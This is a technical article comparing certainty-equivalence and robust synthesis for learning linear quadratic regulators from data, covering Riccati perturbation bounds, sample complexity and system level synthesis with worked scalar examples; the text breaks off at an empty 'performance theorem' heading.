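# Certainty equivalence versus robust synthesis in learned linear control

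## The control problem and the two ways to use an estimated model

Certainty equivalence and robust synthesis are two ways to design a controller for a system whose behavior the designer knows only from data. Both start by fitting a model to experimental data. Certainty equivalence then computes the best controller for the fitted model, as if that model were exact. Robust synthesis also uses an estimate of how wrong the model might be, and computes a single controller that works acceptably on every model that is plausible given the data. Much of the theory comparing them concerns the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), because this problem has an exact solution when the designer knows the system. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training a controller by trial and reward) use LQR as a benchmark for the same reason.

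### The linear quadratic regulator

A linear system moves from one time step to the next by the rule

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t).

The state x(t) is a list of n numbers that describes the system at time t, such as the position and speed of a vehicle. The input u(t) is a list of p numbers that the controller sets, such as motor torques. The noise w(t) is random, has mean zero, and is drawn independently at every step. The matrix A determines how the current state affects the next state, and B determines how the input affects it. In LQR, the controller has exact measurements of the whole state. If the measurements are noisy and partial, the problem becomes LQG (linear quadratic Gaussian control), which is harder.

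The designer picks two positive definite matrices, Q and R, and wants the lowest long-run average of

x(t)ᵀQx(t) + u(t)ᵀRu(t).

The Q term penalizes states far from zero, and the R term penalizes control effort. If the designer knows A and B, the best controller is a fixed matrix K applied to the state, u(t) = Kx(t). J(A, B, K) denotes the average cost of running K on the system (A, B).

The system and its controller form the closed loop, which follows x(t+1) = (A + BK)x(t) + w(t). If every eigenvalue of A + BK is smaller than 1 in absolute value, the effects of disturbances die out and K is a stabilizing controller. Otherwise, they accumulate. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) note in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the average cost is finite exactly when the closed loop is stable. A controller that fails to stabilize the system therefore has infinite cost,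 even if it performed well on the estimated model.

The optimal K comes from the Riccati equation, a matrix equation in one unknown, P:

P = AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA + Q

K = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

The quantity xᵀPx is the extra cost the optimal controller will incur over the whole future because the system is now at x. The equation requires this quantity to equal the current cost plus the value of the same quantity at the next state. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the lowest achievable average cost is σ² times the trace of P (the sum of its diagonal entries).

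The smallest example has one state, one input and A = B = Q = R = 1. Without control, the state is a random walk whose variance grows without limit. The Riccati equation reduces to P² − P − 1 = 0, so P is about 1.618 and K about −0.618. The closed loop then keeps only 38% of any deviation from one step to the next, at an average cost of 1.618σ². More noise raises this cost but doesn't change the optimal controller, because K doesn't depend on σ.

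### From experiments to an uncertainty set

Now suppose the designer knows Q and R but not A and B. The usual remedy is the one that Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) analyze in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*. Start the system at zero, feed it random inputs for T steps, record what happens, and repeat this N times. Then choose the matrices that best predict each recorded state from the state and input just before it:

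(Â, B̂) = the (A, B) that minimizes the sum of ‖x(t+1) − Ax(t) − Bu(t)‖² over all the data.

This is ordinary least squares, so the error shrinks at the usual rate for regression. Stack the recorded states and inputs as the rows of a matrix Z, and the noise terms as the rows of W. The estimation error is then (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀW. ZᵀZ accumulates squares, so it grows in proportion to N. The entries of ZᵀW are sums of products of data and noise, which are as likely to be negative as positive and mostly cancel, so they grow only like √N. The error therefore falls as 1/√N, and halving it takes four times as many experiments.

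Making this rigorous is awkward, because within one experiment the noise feeds into later states, and Z and W are then not independent. Dean and colleagues sidestepped the difficulty by keeping only the last transition of each experiment. For N above a modest minimum they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in B̂ is at most

16 (σ/σᵤ) √((n + 2p) log(36/δ) / N),

where σᵤ is the standard deviation of the test inputs. The bound for Â has the same form, except that a measure of how strongly inputs and noise together excite the least responsive direction of the state takes the place of σᵤ. A system that amplifies whatever enters it is therefore easier to identify than a sluggish one, even though it may well be harder to control. The 1/√N rate is typical and not universal: Mania and colleagues point to results with faster rates for some linear systems.

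An error bound turns directly into an uncertainty set: all pairs (A, B) within a distance ε of the estimate. There is a practical hitch, since the bound for Â depends on the true A and B, which nobody has. One way around it is to compute the set from the recorded data. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, stack all d unknown entries of A and B into one vector θ and use the ellipsoid

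(θ − θ̂)ᵀ(N F̂)(θ − θ̂) ≤ 16(d + log(2/δ)).

Here F̂ estimates the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how much information each experiment provides about each direction in parameter space. The ellipsoid is narrower in directions where the data are more informative. For large enough N, it contains the true system with probability at least 1 − δ.

The other way to set ε is the bootstrap. The designer simulates new datasets from the fitted model, refits a model to each, and measures how far the refitted matrices are from Â and B̂. The 95th percentile of those distances serves as ε. This gives less pessimistic sets than worst-case theory, whose constants, such as the 16 above, are rarely tight. But its coverage is approximate, and Dean and colleagues refer designers of mission-critical systems to the proven bounds. All of these sets assume that the true system is linear and has the state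 the designer wrote down.

### Two designs from one estimate

Each design now fits in one line.

Certainty equivalence: choose K to minimize J(Â, B̂, K).

Robust synthesis: choose K to minimize the maximum of J(A, B, K) over all (A, B) in the uncertainty set.

Certainty equivalence means solving the Riccati equation with Â and B̂ in place of A and B, without using ε. Robust synthesis instead chooses K by its maximum cost over the set of models. An unstable closed loop has infinite cost, so any K with a finite maximum stabilizes every model in the set, including the true system if the set contains it.

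The exact worst-case problem is computationally intractable in general, so practical methods minimize an upper bound on the worst case. Dean and colleagues did this in 2017, and *Data-Driven Stochastic LQR Control with Probabilistic Guarantees and Uncertainty Refinement* (2026) still does, with a different bound. Fujinami and colleagues define the problem slightly differently. They minimize the worst-case gap between a controller's cost on a model and the lowest cost possible on that model, mainly because this gap is easier to analyze.

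The natural yardstick for comparing designs is excess cost: the cost of the learned controller on the true system, minus the lowest cost anyone could achieve there with full knowledge of A and B. The one-dimensional example shows how it behaves. Let the true A be 1, let the designer know B, and say the experiments give Â = 0.9. Certainty equivalence yields K = −0.538 where −0.618 would be best, and the average cost rises from 1.618σ² to 1.640σ². A 10% error in the model costs 1.3% in performance. (Mania and colleagues proved that this is the general pattern: once the model error is small enough, the excess cost shrinks at least as fast as its square.)

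With an error bound of 0.2, the uncertainty set runs from 0.7 to 1.1. The worst model in this range is the most unstable one, A = 1.1, so the robust design is the optimal controller for that model, with K = −0.703. On the true system it also costs about 1.3% more than the optimum, this time because its gain is too large in magnitude. However, its cost is at most 1.774σ² anywhere in the range, while the certainty-equivalent controller's cost can reach 1.885σ². If the estimate had been exactly right, the certainty-equivalent controller would have been optimal, and the robust controller for the resulting range of 0.8 to 1.2 would have cost 5.2% more than the optimum. Both controllers stabilize every model from 0.7 to 1.1 in this example, but in some other systems the certainty-equivalent controller fails to stabilize every model in the uncertainty set.

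Theorems about excess cost nearly always hold only when N is large enough. The minimum amount of data required is called the burn-in. For the robust design of Dean and colleagues, it grows in proportion to n + p, the noise variance, and the square of how strongly the optimal closed loop amplifies disturbances. Before burn-in, learning may help little. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, a 2026 paper on the partially observed problem, notes that when the plausible systems are close enough together, a fixed robust controller that ignores the data can keep the excess cost bounded on all of them. An efficient learner has enough data to beat such a baseline only after burn-in.

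Burn-in figures are amounts of data that suffice for a proof, and Fujinami and colleagues stress that theirs are not necessary conditions. A design with a larger proven burn-in may still work with less data than its theorem requires.

### What the classical theorem covers

The name "certainty equivalence" comes from a theorem in economics and was only later applied to a design method. Herbert Simon proved a version of the theorem in 1956, and Henri Theil extended it in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957). They considered a planner with a quadratic objective and linear dynamics, subject to additive random disturbances. They showed that the best first action is the one the planner would take if every uncertain quantity were certain to equal its mean. LQR has the same property, which is visible in the Riccati equation because the noise variance does not appear there.

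Simon's and Theil's theorem assumes that the decision maker knows the model completely, up to the draw of a random disturbance, as Hansen and Sargent (2004) emphasize in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*. When A and B are estimated, an error in Â multiplies the state and an error in B̂ multiplies the input, so the size of the resulting disturbance depends on what the controller does. If one treats the unknown parameters as extra components of the state, the dynamics contain products of states with states and states with inputs. A linear system with unknown parameters is then a nonlinear stochastic control problem, as Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) put it in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, and the theorem no longer applies.

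Control engineers kept the name anyway, for the rule of plugging in the estimate. In a survey of industrial applications, *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications* (1975), Karl Johan Åström set that rule beside a "cautious" alternative. For a one-dimensional system x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t), with the aim of making the next state as small as possible on average, the two are

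plug-in: u = −(â/b̂)x

cautious: u = −((âb̂ + v_ab)/(b̂² + v_b))x,

where v_b is the variance of the estimate of b and v_ab its covariance with the estimate of a. The less the controller knows about b, the larger v_b and, other things equal, the smaller the input. Set both uncertainty terms to zero and the plug-in rule comes back.

Besides being cautious, the optimal controller accounts for the data its inputs generate, since a larger input gives more information about b. Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced dual control, in which the controller has to steer the system and experiment on it at the same time. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, distinguished passively adaptive policies, which learn from whatever data arrive, from actively adaptive ones, which can choose inputs partly for the information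 they will provide.

They also claimed that, for known linear dynamics and quadratic cost, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if inputs do not affect later uncertainty about the state. Derpich and Yüksel (2022) disproved the "only if" part in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* by constructing a system where inputs do affect later uncertainty but certainty equivalence is still optimal.

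The plug-in rule's loss relative to the optimum depends heavily on the problem. In their 1976 paper, Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated a two-step problem with an unknown gain b, averaging 10,000 runs for each choice of first input. With a high penalty on inputs, the certainty-equivalent first input gave an average cost of 18.16 against an optimum of 17.23. When the penalty was five times smaller, the costs were 17.18 and 12.50, because the plug-in rule's input was now more than twice the optimal size despite great uncertainty about the gain. When the best guess for b was zero, the rule applied no input, which revealed nothing about b, and the average cost was 24.10 against an optimum of 17.60. These are tiny problems with very poor prior knowledge, so the percentages do not carry over to a system with thousands of recorded transitions. They do show that the plug-in rule is a heuristic when A and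 B are unknown, and that any case for it must rest on something other than Simon's and Theil's theorem.

When all N experiments come before the design, there is no reason for the controller to probe the system, because later observations will not change the controller. The remaining choice is how much caution to build in. For a given amount of data, the two criteria, cost on the true system and whether the controller stabilizes it at all, can favor different designs.

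## Why trusting the estimate costs only the square of its error

If the estimated matrices are off by a small ε, the certainty-equivalent controller's excess cost is at most of order ε². Fiechter proved a bound of order ε, assuming that the controller stabilizes the true system. Tu and Recht later showed that the excess cost shrinks like ε² in the limit of small errors, and Mania and colleagues proved a quadratic bound with explicit constants for any error below a threshold.

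Their proof follows the error through the Riccati solution P, then the controller K, then the cost. The one-dimensional example with A = B = Q = R = 1, and a designer who knows B, shows the pattern:

| Estimate of A | Change in P | Change in K | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.248 | 0.156 | 0.0891σ² |
| 0.90 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.0215σ² |
| 0.95 | 0.070 | 0.041 | 0.0053σ² |

Halving the model error roughly halves the changes in P and K, but it divides the excess cost by about four.

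### From the model to the controller

The true system has Riccati solution P and optimal controller K*, and the estimated system has counterparts P̂ and K̂. The norm ‖M‖ of a matrix M is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector, and ε bounds both ‖Â − A‖ and ‖B̂ − B‖. We assume for now that ‖P̂ − P‖ ≤ f(ε), where f(ε) is roughly proportional to ε when ε is small. Finding such an f is the hardest part of the argument, and we treat it separately below.

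Once P is available, the optimal input at state x is the u that minimizes

½uᵀRu + ½(Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu),

which is half the cost of the input now plus half the future cost from the state it leads to. As a function of u, this is a bowl. Its curvature is at least the smallest eigenvalue of R, and Mania and colleagues scale the problem so that this eigenvalue is at least 1. (Multiplying Q and R by the same number doesn't change the optimal controller.) Replacing A, B and P with their estimates changes the slope of the bowl by an amount of order f(ε). When the curvature is at least 1, a change in slope can move the lowest point by no more than the size of that change. Working through the constants gives

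‖K̂ − K*‖ ≤ 7Γ³f(ε),

where Γ is one plus the largest of the norms of A, B, P and K*.

### Why the cost has no first-order term

Up to this point the error has only passed through in proportion. The square comes from an exact formula for the excess cost of any stabilizing controller K:

J(A, B, K) − J(A, B, K*) = tr(Σ(K)(K − K*)ᵀ(R + BᵀPB)(K − K*)).

Here Σ(K) is the long-run covariance of the state when K runs on the true system. The formula comes from *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018), which uses it to study gradient descent on K.

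One can derive it by completing the square. Because P solves the Riccati equation, every state x and input u satisfy

xᵀQx + uᵀRu + (Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu) = xᵀPx + (u − K*x)ᵀ(R + BᵀPB)(u − K*x).

Departing from the optimal input at a single step therefore adds a penalty quadratic in the departure. Averaging both sides over a long run of the controller K gives its excess cost. The next state is Ax + Bu plus noise, and the noise contributes σ² tr(P) per step, which is the lowest achievable cost. If the closed loop is stable, the average of xᵀPx is the same at one step as at the next, so those terms cancel. The excess over this minimum is the average penalty, which is the trace in the formula. For Â = 0.9 in the example, R + BᵀPB is 2.618, the controller error is 0.0804 and Σ(K̂) is 1.272σ², so the excess cost is 2.618 × 0.0804² × 1.272σ², or 0.0215σ², as in the table.

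The formula has only a quadratic term because the cost is a smooth function and is therefore flat at its minimum, K*. *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (2019) has a version that compares any two stabilizing controllers. It contains an additional term, linear in the difference between them, which vanishes when the gradient of the cost is zero at the reference controller, as it is at K*.

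The same flatness is visible in terms of the model. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, collect the unknown parameters in a vector θ and expand the excess cost as

½(θ̂ − θ)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ) + smaller terms.

H is the cost Hessian, a matrix that measures how strongly an error in each parameter direction raises the cost of the resulting controller. Errors of equal size can raise the cost by very different amounts. In the one-dimensional example, a small error in A raises it nine times as much as an equal error in B. If the error in B is three times the error in A, with the same sign, the cost does not rise to second order because the two effects on K cancel.

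Vignola and colleagues also allow R to be singular, meaning that some inputs are unpenalized, as long as every unpenalized input affects the state. If R = 0 in one dimension, the optimal K is −A/B, so an error that multiplies A and B by the same factor is harmless at any size. A bound in terms of ε alone can't reflect any of this, because it must hold even when the whole error lies in the direction that raises the control cost most.

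### The theorem and the 1/N rate

We still need to bound Σ(K̂), which depends on how quickly the closed loop damps disturbances. Let L = A + BK* be the optimal closed loop, and choose γ below 1 but above the absolute value of every eigenvalue of L. Let τ be the smallest number for which ‖Lᵏ‖ ≤ τγᵏ at every step k. Even a stable system can amplify a disturbance before damping it, and τ measures this temporary growth. If K̂ is close enough to K*, relative to (1 − γ)/τ, the closed loop under K̂ is also stable and damps disturbances almost as fast, with γ replaced by (1 + γ)/2.

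Theorem 1 of Mania and colleagues puts the pieces together. If Q and R are positive definite and there are no more inputs than states, then

excess cost ≤ 200 σ² p Γ⁹ (τ²/(1 − γ²)) f(ε)²,

provided that the right-hand side is smaller than σ². In words, the bound is 200 times the product of the noise variance, the number of inputs p, the ninth power of the size measure Γ, a factor that grows as the optimal closed loop gets closer to instability, and the square of the error in P. The ninth power comes from squaring the Γ³ in the controller bound and adding another Γ³ for R + BᵀPB. Mania and colleagues chose short expressions over tight ones, and point out that longer expressions would give smaller powers.

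Since the model error ε from N experiments is typically of order 1/√N, the excess cost falls as 1/N, as does the extra squared prediction error in linear regression. The theorem holds regardless of how ε was obtained, so if a system allows ε to shrink faster, the excess cost also falls faster.

### How far the Riccati solution can move

Mania and colleagues use a short example to show that f(ε) can't have the ideal form, a constant times ε with the same constant and threshold for every system. Let the true system be (A, B) = (1, ε) and the estimate (1, 0). They differ by ε, which can be arbitrarily small. But in the estimated system the input has no effect and the state is a random walk, so no controller has finite cost and P̂ doesn't exist.

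The trouble builds up gradually as B approaches zero. With A = Q = R = 1 and B = b, the Riccati solution is

P = ½(1 + √(1 + 4/b²)),

which is 1.6 for b = 1, 10.5 for b = 0.1 and 100.5 for b = 0.01. P grows like 1/b, and its sensitivity to an error in b grows like 1/b². An error larger than b can even give the estimate the wrong sign, and then the plug-in controller pushes the state in the wrong direction. Any valid bound therefore has to include some measure of how close the system is to being uncontrollable in this way.

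Mania and colleagues give two such bounds. One needs only stabilizability, meaning that some K stabilizes the true system, along with conditions on the cost that hold whenever Q and R are positive definite. It bounds ‖P̂ − P‖ by a universal constant times

ε (τ²/(1 − γ²)) (1 + ‖A‖)² (1 + ‖P‖)² (1 + ‖B‖) (1 + ‖R⁻¹‖),

for ε below a threshold that depends on the same quantities. The proof builds on a method of Konstantinov and colleagues. It rewrites the two Riccati equations as a map whose only admissible fixed point is the difference P̂ − P. Within a ball whose radius is proportional to ε, this map sends the ball into itself and at least halves the distance between any two points. The fixed point must then lie in the ball, so P̂ − P is at most of order ε.

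The other bound makes the stronger assumption of controllability, which means that inputs can take the state from any starting point to any target in at most n steps. For a number of steps ℓ, let ν be the smallest singular value of the matrix [B, AB, …, A^(ℓ−1)B]. When ν is large, small inputs are enough to move the state. The bound is proportional to the product of ε‖P‖(1 + 1/ν)(1 + ‖B‖)², ℓ^(5/2), the condition number of the cost matrices, and factors that depend on how fast the powers of A grow.

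Its proof is more direct. Without noise, xᵀPx is the lowest total cost of bringing the state from x to zero. The proof starts with the optimal trajectory of the true system and chooses inputs that make the estimated system's state match this trajectory every ℓ steps. Controllability guarantees that such inputs exist, and they differ from the original ones by order ε, so the cost also differs by order ε. The optimal cost for the estimated system is no higher than the cost of these inputs, so xᵀP̂x exceeds xᵀPx by at most order ε. Swapping the roles of the two systems gives the bound in the other direction.

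The controllability bound requires a stronger assumption than the stabilizability bound, but it can be sharper. For a two-state system with A = 1.01 times the identity and inputs of strength 1 and β, the stabilizability bound grows like ε/β⁴ as β goes to zero, while the controllability bound grows like ε/β³.

Newton, Balzano and Seiler (2026), in *A Frequency Domain Approach to Bounding Riccati Equation Perturbations*, derive another bound that is linear in ε. In place of τ and γ, they use the peak of ‖(zI − L)⁻¹‖ over complex numbers z on or outside the unit circle, which is the largest amplification of a disturbance at any frequency. They also weaken the assumption on Q, which may put zero weight on some directions of the state as long as any motion that adds nothing to the cost dies out by itself. This covers problems where the designer cares about only a few of the state variables. The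 bound is hard to rank against the earlier ones because it uses a different stability measure, and the theorem gives no formula for the threshold on ε.

### One number for the whole bound

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, replaced this collection of constants with the norm of P. They scale the problem so that R is the identity, every eigenvalue of Q is at least 1 and the noise has unit variance, which makes ‖P‖ at least 1. Their theorem then needs only stabilizability. If

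ε ≤ 1/(54‖P‖⁵),

the certainty-equivalent controller stabilizes the true system, and its excess cost is at most

142‖P‖⁸(‖Â − A‖²_F + ‖B̂ − B‖²_F),

where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries.

To prove it, they draw a straight line from the true system to the estimate and follow the Riccati solution P(t) along it, with t running from 0 to 1. Differentiating the Riccati equation gives

‖P′(t)‖ ≤ 4ε‖P(t)‖³.

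The solution can therefore grow quickly only where it is already large. In the worst case it grows like the solution of the scalar equation z′ = 4εz³ with z(0) = ‖P‖, which is

z(t) = ‖P‖/√(1 − 8ε‖P‖²t).

The bound z(t) blows up at t = 1/(8ε‖P‖²). If 8ε‖P‖² < 1, this happens after the line ends at t = 1, so P(t) stays finite along the whole line. The estimated system is therefore stabilizable, and ‖P̂‖ is at most z(1). Simchowitz and Foster call this the self-bounding ordinary differential equation (ODE) method. The calculation also shows that P̂ exists, which the earlier proofs establish through a contraction or through controllability.

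The remaining steps produce the fifth and eighth powers. A similar derivative bound shows that the controller changes by at most a constant times ‖P‖^(7/2) ε. To keep the true closed loop safely stable, the proof requires B(K̂ − K*) to be at most 1/(5‖P‖^(3/2)). Together these two conditions limit ε to a constant over ‖P‖⁵. The excess cost is at most ‖P‖ times the square of the controller change, so it is at most of order ‖P‖⁸ε². Others have since used these bounds, including Fujinami and colleagues in their 2025 analysis.

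Some dependence on P is unavoidable, since the lower bounds in *The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) for learning a controller from offline data also scale with the eigenvalues of the Riccati solution. Those bounds don't establish that the fifth and eighth powers are necessary. According to *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022), quantities like P can grow so fast with the number of states that they dominate every polynomial term in a bound.

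### The controller must already stabilize the system

All of these results require K̂ to stabilize the true system. The trace formula holds only for stabilizing controllers, because its derivation assumes that the average size of the state converges. If K̂ does not stabilize the system, the excess cost is infinite and cannot be bounded by any power of ε.

The quadratic rule also becomes inaccurate well before the controller fails to stabilize the system. In the one-dimensional example, the excess cost is about 2.1ε²σ² for small errors in A. For an estimate of 0.1, an error of 0.9, the rule gives 1.7σ². The actual excess cost is 8.6σ², because the controller is so weak that disturbances take a long time to die out and Σ(K̂) is large. With an estimate of zero, the controller does nothing, the state is a random walk and the cost is infinite.

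How small ε must be was the main objection when Mania and colleagues submitted their paper to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. One of the published reviews argues that the theorems cover errors that are "almost never practical". The reviewer took the version that combines Theorem 1 with the controllability bound, and considered a system with four inputs, ℓ = 4, and the values 2 for Γ, τ and the growth factor of A. The bound then contains the product

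4 · 4⁵ · 2¹⁵ · 2⁶ · 2¹² · 2² = 2⁴⁷,

and since the whole bound has to stay below σ², ε must be about 2⁻²³, or one ten-millionth. If the error is of order 1/√N, this takes on the order of 10¹⁴ experiments. The reviewer concluded that the faster rate didn't make up for constants so much larger than those of Dean and colleagues. The meta-review of Mania and colleagues repeats the concern about the constants but credits the paper with a detailed and honest comparison to earlier work.

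The objection is correct about what the theorem guarantees, but the guarantee can be much weaker than the controller's actual performance because the proofs chain together many worst-case inequalities, each of which loosens the bound. In the one-dimensional example with σ = 1, the condition of Simchowitz and Foster allows errors up to 0.0017. Direct calculation shows that the plug-in controller stabilizes this system even when A and B are both off by as much as 0.5, about 300 times more. The coefficient of the squared error is about 6,700 in their bound, while the actual coefficient for errors in A is 2.1. The ε² scaling therefore describes the effect of small errors reliably, but the thresholds in these theorems poorly predict how small the errors must be for it to hold. One mild scalar system doesn't show how loose the bounds are for other systems, though, and a system with a large P may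 actually be fragile.

That direct calculation requires the true A and B, which a designer doesn't have for a real plant. Simchowitz and Foster offer a test that uses only the estimate and its error bound ε. If the bound is correct and ε ≤ 1/(162‖P̂‖⁵), the true system satisfies their closeness condition and the certainty-equivalent controller stabilizes it. Until the estimate passes, their algorithm keeps running a controller already known to stabilize the system. Vignola and colleagues use a similar safeguard. Their algorithm returns permanently to the known controller if the estimated Riccati equation has no stabilizing solution, if the computed gain is too large, or if the state leaves a preset range.

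So computing the certainty-equivalent controller requires no error bound, but certifying it does. The certification test is strict. With an estimate of 0.9 in the one-dimensional example, the test passes only if ε is below 0.0009, although the controller works well even with an actual error of 0.1. Dean and colleagues' guarantee for robust synthesis tolerates considerably larger errors, but its bound on the excess cost is linear in ε.

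## How robust synthesis obtains its guarantee

Solving the exact worst-case problem requires two nested searches, both of them hard. The inner search finds the worst model for a given controller, and the outer search finds the controller with the lowest worst-case cost. Dean and colleagues instead minimize an upper bound on the worst-case cost, and this bound also provides their guarantee.

### Why the exact problem is intractable

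Checking that even one fixed controller stabilizes every model in a set can be infeasible. *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (Braatz, Young and colleagues, 1994) proved that deciding whether some combination of bounded parameter errors makes a system unstable is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

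The proof by Braatz and colleagues turns an optimization problem into a question about stability. The problem is to decide whether a quadratic function of many variables, each confined to an interval, can reach a given value k. This is NP-complete when the function curves upward in some directions and downward in others. They treat each variable as an uncertain parameter and the function's value as the gain from an input to an output. They then construct a system that permitted parameter errors can destabilize exactly when the function can reach k. The stability problem is less than four times the size of the quadratic problem, so a fast stability test would also solve the quadratic problem quickly.

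This result covers a broad class of problems, some of which are easy. Dean and colleagues place robust LQR in this class but do not separately prove that their version is hard. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) reports that exact computation is still impractical and that research concentrates on computable bounds.

Control engineers already had heuristics that often found good robust controllers, but Dean and colleagues knew of no result that bounded the performance loss in terms of the size of the model error. Without such a bound, engineers cannot work out how much data a design needs.

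### Searching over responses instead of controllers

The outer search is hard because the set of stabilizing controllers is not convex, so the average of two stabilizing controllers may not stabilize the system. Suppose a system has two states and B is the identity, so the designer can give A + BK any value. One controller produces the closed loop [[0, 4], [0, 0]] and another produces [[0, 0], [4, 0]], where the inner brackets are rows. Either one removes a disturbance completely within two steps. Their average produces [[0, 2], [2, 0]], which has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so disturbances double at every step.

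Dean and colleagues avoid this by using system level synthesis, a framework from *A System Level Approach to Controller Synthesis* (2016). They search over the closed-loop responses, which are matrices Φx(k) and Φu(k) that give the effect of a disturbance on the state and the input k steps later.

x(t) = Φx(1)w(t−1) + Φx(2)w(t−2) + …

u(t) = Φu(1)w(t−1) + Φu(2)w(t−2) + …

For a fixed matrix K, Φx(k) is (A + BK)^(k−1), and these powers of K make the original search nonconvex. In terms of the responses, the dynamics only require that

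Φx(1) = I and Φx(k+1) = AΦx(k) + BΦu(k).

Conversely, any stable responses that satisfy these equations come from some stabilizing linear controller. Because the equations are linear, the average of two valid responses is also valid. In the example, the averaged response to a disturbance is [[0, 2], [2, 0]] at the second step and zero after that. The controller that produces this response must use past states as well as the current one, so no single matrix K can reproduce it.

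The average cost is also a convex function of the responses:

J = σ² Σₖ tr(Φx(k)ᵀQΦx(k) + Φu(k)ᵀRΦu(k)).

If the designer knew A and B, LQR would be a convex problem in Φx and Φu, and solving it would give the same controller as the Riccati equation.

### Model error as feedback

In practice the designer has to compute the responses from Â and B̂. The true system follows

x(t+1) = Âx(t) + B̂u(t) + d(t), where d(t) = w(t) + (A − Â)x(t) + (B − B̂)u(t).

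This is the estimated model with the disturbance d in place of w. The state and input are therefore the designed responses to d. Substituting them into the definition of d gives

d = w + Δd, where Δ = (A − Â)Φx + (B − B̂)Φu.

Here Φx, Φu and Δ are maps from one signal to another. The model error acts as a feedback loop around the design because a disturbance moves the state, and the state, multiplied by the error, adds to the disturbance.

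The effect dies out if Δ shrinks every signal that passes through it. The H-infinity norm of a system G, written ‖G‖∞, is the largest factor by which G can multiply the size of a signal, where size is the square root of the sum of squares over all time. For the systems considered here, it equals the peak of ‖G(z)‖ over complex numbers z with |z| = 1, each of which corresponds to a frequency. In the one-dimensional example with A = B = Q = R = 1, the optimal closed loop keeps 38% of a deviation at each step, so a constant disturbance of 1 pushes the state toward 1 + 0.382 + 0.382² + … = 1.618. No other frequency has a larger effect, so the H-infinity norm from disturbance to state is 1.618.

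Suppose ‖Δ‖∞ is at most some γ below 1. The noise w produces an extra disturbance Δw of at most γ times its size, which produces another of at most γ² times its size, and so on. The total is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) times the size of w. This is the small-gain theorem, and it shows that the controller stabilizes the true system. The same factor limits the effect on performance:

√J(A, B, K) ≤ √J(Â, B̂, K) / (1 − γ).

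The average cost on the true system is therefore at most the cost on the estimated model divided by (1 − γ)². (The 2017 paper uses "cost" for the square root at this point, so its formulas divide by 1 − γ only once. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, write the root explicitly.)

The designer can't compute Δ, which contains the unknown errors, but does have the bounds ‖Â − A‖ ≤ ε_A and ‖B̂ − B‖ ≤ ε_B. Dean and colleagues use them to show that ‖Δ‖∞ is at most

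H = ‖[(ε_A/√α)Φx ; (ε_B/√(1−α))Φu]‖∞,

where the semicolon means that one response is stacked on top of the other, and α is any number between 0 and 1 that divides the allowance between errors in A and errors in B. H contains only known quantities and is convex in the responses. If H is below 1, the controller stabilizes every model within the error bounds.

### The optimization over γ

The design problem is now to minimize the bound on the true cost:

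minimize over γ in [0, 1): 1/(1 − γ) × the lowest √J(Â, B̂, K) among responses with H ≤ γ,

where the responses must also satisfy the linear equations for Â and B̂. For each γ the inner problem is convex. The outer problem is a search over a single number, and its objective has no separate local minima to get stuck in.

A small γ forces the closed loop to damp disturbances quickly, which raises the cost on the estimated model, while a large γ relaxes this requirement but increases the bound. The one-dimensional example with known B, Â = 0.9 and ε_A = 0.2 shows this trade-off when the search is restricted to fixed gains K. Costs are in units of σ².

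| γ | K | Cost on the estimated model | Guaranteed cost | Actual worst cost, A from 0.7 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | −0.900 | 1.81 | 2.83 | 1.89 |
| 0.231 | −0.766 | 1.62 | 2.73 | 1.79 |
| 0.250 | −0.700 | 1.55 | 2.76 | 1.77 |
| 0.300 | −0.567 | 1.49 | 3.03 | 1.85 |
| 0.314 | −0.538 | 1.48 | 3.15 | 1.89 |

The last row is the certainty-equivalent controller. The method picks γ = 0.231, which gives a more aggressive controller than the exact worst-case design, whose K is −0.703. If the true A is 1, the method's controller has a control cost 3.8% above the optimum, compared with 1.3% for both the exact worst-case design and certainty equivalence.

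Any responses that satisfy the constraints give a controller that is guaranteed to stabilize the true system, so the solver can stop early or approximate the best γ. If the error bounds are too large, the program has no solution, and the designer knows that the method can't guarantee stability with those bounds. Solving the Riccati equation for Â and B̂ gives no such warning. A robust controller may still exist when the program has no solution, because H < 1 is sufficient but not necessary for stability.

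*Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) extends the method to problems with limits on states and inputs. It adds a second number, τ, for how much the model error may enlarge the states and inputs relative to those limits. Any solution with both γ and τ below 1 stabilizes the true system.

The responses are infinitely long, so the program has infinitely many unknowns. Dean and colleagues offer two finite versions. The more accurate one keeps only the first L steps of each response and treats the missing tail as additional model error. L needs to grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε, and L = 32 was enough in their experiments. The simpler version looks for a fixed matrix K and uses one matrix to certify both the cost and the H-infinity constraint, which raises the cost slightly. Both are semidefinite programs (convex problems with matrix constraints) for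 each fixed γ. Standard solvers handle these well for small systems, but Fujinami and colleagues consider the computation a drawback of robust control, since gradient methods for certainty equivalence extend more easily to large or nonlinear systems.

### The performance theorem

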